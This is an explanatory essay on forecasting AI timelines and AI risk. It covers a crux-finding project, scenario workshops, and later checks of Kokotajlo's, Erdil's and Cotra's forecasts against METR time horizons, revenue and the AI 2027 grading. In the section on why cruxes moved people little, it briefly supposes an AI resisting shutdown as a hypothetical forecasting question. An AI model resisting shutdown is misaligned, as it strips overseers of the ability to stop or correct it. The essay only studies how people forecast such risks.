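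| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | Narrows by 0.57% |
| Three of five named safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 0% | 2.43% | Widens by 10.33% |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 0% | 0.48% | Widens by 1.01% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0% | 0.29% | Widens by 1.64% |
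| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% | Narrows by 0.09% |

The best shared crux was the question about METR. The middle-ranked pair of participants were 22.7 points apart on the main question. Their gap would grow to 30.33 points if METR found the dangerous abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it did not. Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement behaves the same way at stage 4. The middle-ranked pair's combined chance of a positive finding was about 22%, and Rosenberg and colleagues put their expected gap at 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5% on the logarithmic measure. Weighting the two gaps directly by their probabilities gives about 21.7 points.

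Economic growth and many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often cite them in arguments about AI risk. Some participants pointed out that 4% growth would not be very surprising, since the United States had managed it in the late 1990s. Others could not tell whether growth caused by AI would be good news, as a sign that people could use AI safely, or bad news, as a sign that AI had become powerful.

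Both groups learned most from whether people they already trusted would change their minds, but this did little to bring the groups closer to agreement. In one pair, the worried participant would have halved a 30% forecast if the named safety researchers halved theirs, while the sceptic would not have moved at all. The worried participant gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their forecasts, and the sceptic gave them 1%. If the researchers did not do so, as both expected, the worried participant would become more worried and the gap would widen.

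Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, not because of the project. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement.

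The researchers suggested several reasons why the cruxes had so little effect:

- Events before 2030 may not reveal much about the decades up to 2100.
- Someone who starts at 0.1% cannot expect to move far. It would be inconsistent for them to give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%.
- The project may have missed the best questions.
- People may imagine different things when they read the same question. Told that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried participant might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that barely met the criteria.

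They also did not ask how people would react to several events happening together. Each group had 11 people, so chance could have changed the order of many of the questions.

The result is a reason not to expect too much from cruxes, but the 5% figure should not be applied to timelines. The median participant in each group gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups mostly disagreed about what would happen after that. An advance in AI coding could greatly change someone's forecast of when such systems will arrive while barely changing their forecast of whether those systems will wipe out humanity.

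Limited movement is also common when opponents work together in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% said somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more refined without either one winning.

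### Scenario workshops

Kokotajlo wrote the only scenario in the dialogue, so the others could react only to events he had chosen. The closing remarks in Habryka proposed a more symmetrical version, in which everyone writes a sequence of events and the others say how they would update at each step. Kokotajlo suggested improvements to the design in the comments, and he and others later ran similar exercises several times.

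*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes one of them. Each participant wrote a five-stage scenario leading to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). They then reviewed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. To guide the discussion, participants asked what their own median date for superintelligence would be if they saw another person's scenario come true up to a given stage. They asked similar questions about the chance that humanity would lose control of its future.

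Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found writing more valuable than discussion. One organiser thought its main benefit was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. Kokotajlo's later exercises concentrated on writing for the same reason. The feedback does not show whether participants' forecasts improved or came closer together. Greenblatt also understood that participants valued the exercises, but was not sure how many had changed their minds.

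AISST, a student group concerned with AI safety, tried a version without the conditional estimates, so members did not have to say how likely superintelligence or disaster would be by the end of one another's scenarios. The organisers thought this improved the exercise. They also added forecasts of AI scores on seven benchmarks, including tests of programming and web browsing, for the end of January 2025, which gave the group predictions it could check within a year or so. They said afterwards that they should have used about three benchmarks or allowed much more time.

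## Checking the cruxes against the evidence of 2024 to 2026

### The scenario, stage by stage

The last date in Kokotajlo's scenario, the third quarter of 2026, has passed without superintelligence. Earlier in 2026, in a comment under Habryka's post, he judged that AI had roughly reached stage 4 of the scenario, some months late. In that stage, millions of people treat a model as a colleague. His one reservation was that real models did not yet learn continually from their customers' tasks, as the scenario's model does, although companies were updating them with extra training about once a month.

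Replies also questioned other parts of the match, suggesting that customers' data might explain little of the improvement in new models. Programmers did treat AI as a colleague, but one commenter who tried it for other work still used it mainly as a chatbot and did not trust it with everyday errands. Another reply placed AI at stage 4 in some ways and stage 3 in others.

The commenter also checked the credences of 2023, under which reaching stage 4 should have made Kokotajlo 90% confident of AGI by 2027, Cotra 75% and Erdil 30%. The commenter reasoned that, if stage 4 had now arrived as they imagined it, they should hold those credences about the next two and a half years, but guessed that all three were less confident. Erdil confirmed this for himself. He could not remember how he had interpreted stage 4, but concluded that he must have had something more impressive in mind. He also thought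 that the warning that the stages were too vague to judge had proved correct.

Erdil placed the world of 2026 at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023, and thought that a rise from 6% to 30% would need a world above the 90th. The averaging rule supports him. If he had given a 20% to 25% chance to progress at least this fast, seeing it could raise his 6% to no more than 24% to 30%. It would reach that limit only if he had thought AGI by 2027 impossible in every slower world.

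Another commenter multiplied each interval since November 2023 by 1.7 and found that the scenario then fit well. The table uses the same factor for stages 5 and 6, which the commenter did not date.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Date after stretching | The commenter's dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Third quarter of 2024 | Early 2025 | Second quarter of 2025, with OpenAI's o3 model |
| 3 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2025, when agents became much more autonomous |
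| 4 | Third quarter of 2025 | Late 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026, as a forecast |
| 5 | Early 2026 | Autumn 2027 | |
| 6 | Third quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | |

Kokotajlo agreed, but repeated that the scenario had never been his median. He would have predicted the same events stretched by another one or two years, which puts superintelligence between late 2027 and late 2028. The stretched dates fall towards the late end of that range.

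### The transfer test and the engineer criterion

The transfer test was the crux from the dialogue most likely to change Erdil's view, but he based his later updates on other evidence. The commenter who dated stage 3 to late 2025 judged it by how well agents could code unsupervised and ignored its clause about playing games on the first try.

The test is also hard to apply to the leading models. They learn from enormous collections of text, code and practice tasks, so outsiders can't easily establish that any genre of game is new to them. But Kokotajlo's reservation about continual learning suggests that one weakness that motivated the test, difficulty learning new skills on the job, remained in 2026.

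The engineer criterion remains open until late November 2027. In his comment on the stages, Kokotajlo does not say whether AI can yet replace the engineers he would need for his experiments. By late 2025, the commenter with the stretched dates felt comfortable letting AI write code without reviewing all of it. That is encouraging for Kokotajlo's side, but the criterion is stricter, since Kokotajlo does not code and would have to rely on the AI to find its own mistakes.

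### Erdil's median world

Erdil's description of a typical future included two checkable predictions. He expected individual AI companies to have revenues of around $30 billion a year in ten years, and thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in five years. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, less than two years after the dialogue. By about spring 2026, after two and a half years, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of around $60 billion, so at least one of them must have reached about $30 billion.

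Both milestones therefore arrived three to four times as fast as Erdil had expected, but his timeline shortened by much less. In a 2025 comment under Habryka's post, he moved his median for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years away to 30, or about 2055. Revenue had impressed him most. But he saw no reason to divide his forecast by two or three, because he thought that coherence over long contexts, agency and the ability to plan and manage a task were still roughly on trend. He had expected the systems of 2030 to lack these abilities. Medals and revenue were part of his median forecast, but they were not cruxes for him.

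Kokotajlo doubted that progress being "on trend" was a reason for long timelines. As he recalled METR's results, time horizons had been doubling about every 200 days and had reached 40 minutes. If that continued, he expected AI to do a day's autonomous research or coding as well as a professional in about four years. He added that succeeding at half of all tasks of a given length is not the same as doing them as well as a human, and thought he should consider this difference further. About a year later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours, well ahead of the trend he had quoted.

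In his 2026 comment, Erdil conceded that his predictions about the pace of progress had been consistently too pessimistic. He had been hedging against the possibility that scaling existing methods would hit a bottleneck, the same doubt that had separated him from Kokotajlo and Cotra in 2023. He did not give a new median, but he still put the chance of superintelligent AGI within a few years below 30%.

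### Faster agents and missing assistants

Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra began funding benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, which made her own expectations easier to check. She expected AI to take two to three years to master the benchmarks, and to be about halfway there by the end of 2024. When she reviewed the results in early 2025, she found that AI was on course to master them in one to one and a half years.

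One reply disputed part of Cotra's evidence. In a government evaluation on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, the models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took humans more than 40 minutes. That evaluation did not include o3, the strongest model at the time. Cotra argued that the 40-minute figure was the fastest professional team's time, and that an ordinary specialist would need much longer.

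Her other indicator suggested a longer timeline. Cotra had expected an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it, and she had expected it before AI could do coding tasks of an hour or more. The coding ability came first. She still found agents useless for her own work, while friends who programmed were giving them tasks of up to an hour. She said her timeline would have been as short as Kokotajlo's if she had seen both the faster benchmark progress and the assistants.

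Kokotajlo drew almost no conclusion from the missing assistants. He had long expected useful ones to appear only a year or two before superintelligence, because a company with a popular assistant could soon build a version that sped up its own research. In a 2021 scenario he had dated their arrival to early 2026, so he would have predicted their absence in 2024. Cotra attributed the disagreement to different causal models. Someone who expects powerful technology to become gradually more useful to everybody should see the missing assistants as strong evidence of delay, and she placed herself between that view and his.

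In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within two months she withdrew the forecast as much too conservative, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). METR's set included 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

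She also explained why horizons might grow even faster from there. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but managers routinely break months-long projects into pieces. If AI agents can complete 80-hour pieces and other agents can assign and track them, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

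Her forecast for time horizons rose fourfold, but her estimate for the main question barely moved. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research without humans by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her that this seemed high, and the new results mainly restored her confidence that it was about right. She thought that research also required judgement and creativity, at which AI still seemed worse than human researchers, and considered full automation much more likely within three to five years.

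Greenblatt revised his expectations in the same direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE means software engineering, he wrote that he had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be a decent amount faster. Part of his reasoning was that more useful AI is evidence that AI is further along and also speeds up the research that produces the next models.

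### How fast was *AI 2027* coming true?

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* by comparing actual progress on each quantity with the progress they had predicted. They found that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including one that computer-using assistants would struggle to find many users.

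The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which was not the two men's main uncertainty, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave between 58% and 66%. Counting all the predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Steve Newman, the engineer who had challenged Kokotajlo's median in 2023, objected that the most important quantity was how much AI speeds up AI research, since the scenario depends on that feedback. The graders had scored it at only 17%. They had given higher scores to benchmark results and data centres, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice.

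Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had predicted AI would raise researchers' speed from 1.25 to 1.45 times normal over a year, but later estimated that it had risen from 1.10 to 1.29. The gain of 0.19 is almost as large as the predicted 0.20, but measured from the original starting point it is only 0.04, so progress scores 20%. They also pointed out that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so their figures for it are educated guesses.

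The reply rebuts the charge that progress was only a sixth as fast as predicted. The scenario was still wrong, because AI was contributing less to research in 2025 than in the scenario, so it had further to go.

The evidence from revenue was more favourable to the scenario, because the leading companies' revenue moved ahead of its predictions soon after the grading. Newman agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but thought it low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied. He took this as a sign that businesses were finding AI hard to use, or that the benchmarks missed important weaknesses. One of his readers rejected revenue as evidence, arguing that language models are inherently limited and superintelligence will need different methods. Someone who holds that view has no reason to change their forecast because of a time horizon graph either.

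Another reader argued that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that. Accurate predictions in the first part do not confirm the second. Newman similarly thought the rival views would differ little in their predictions until very powerful AI arrived. Lifland expected useful evidence before then, but worried that it would need careful interpretation and that many people would not change their views in response.

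When Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague repeated the grading in mid-2026, they found that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. They had dropped some older predictions, so not all of the increase since the earlier grading reflects faster progress. AI would take over coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

### Why the forecasters added new yardsticks

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, forecasts when an AI company will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

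Kokotajlo and Lifland both relied heavily on time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human three years, but he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The second change shows the weakness of the measure, since METR can estimate the current horizon but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The group came to doubt whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate.

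In its mid-2026 update the group therefore added two more ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company to the level that its forecasters think an Automated Coder would bring. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every d months, the waiting time is:

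months = d × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Keeping his other two figures and changing only the present uplift gives:

| Uplift in mid-2026 | Basis | Months until the Automated Coder |
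|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

METR considered its figure too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's employees may overestimate the help they get. This wide disagreement about how much AI helps now changes the date by about two and a half years. The doubling time matters as much, because a doubling time of ten months would double every figure in the last column.

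Uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizons, but it is harder to measure. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to all of them. The group also acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

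### Did the forecasts converge?

Cotra's and Kokotajlo's timelines moved closer together. In early 2025 Greenblatt described his own timeline as the geometric mean of the two they had given in the dialogue, which is about seven years for medians of 4 and 13 years. Cotra said hers was now similar to his, or a little longer. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027 at that point, but his timeline lengthened during 2025 before shortening again in 2026. Erdil had moved about a decade towards them but was still more than twenty years away.

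The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare because they concern different events:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI does all AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Late 2025 | "Powerful AI", in Anthropic's sense | About 6% by early 2027 |
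| Erdil | 2025 | Complete automation of remote jobs | Median of about 2055 |

Some of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and Erdil's 2055 comes from their different definitions, since an AI could replace a company's programmers years before it could do every other remote job. But Kokotajlo expects automated coding to lead quickly to systems that match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with about a year between the start of that process and superintelligence. On his view, the definitions cannot explain a gap of 27 years, so most of the disagreement is real. However, Erdil gave his figure before he admitted that he had been too pessimistic.

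The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution, with probability spread over a wide range of dates. A broad distribution can still respond to evidence. Someone who trusted Kokotajlo and Erdil equally in 2023 would have given AGI by 2027 a 28% chance, the average of their 50% and 6%. With the invented probabilities used earlier, Kokotajlo gives stage 4 a 30% chance of arriving on time and Erdil gives it 10%. If it did arrive on time, this person should then trust Kokotajlo three times as much as Erdil, because he had considered that outcome three times as likely.

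One can also begin by trusting some people more than others. In 2025 Cotra chose to defer heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who understood the arguments and worked with the latest systems every day. She gave less weight to employees of AI companies. They had the most direct experience, but some had predicted that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2025.
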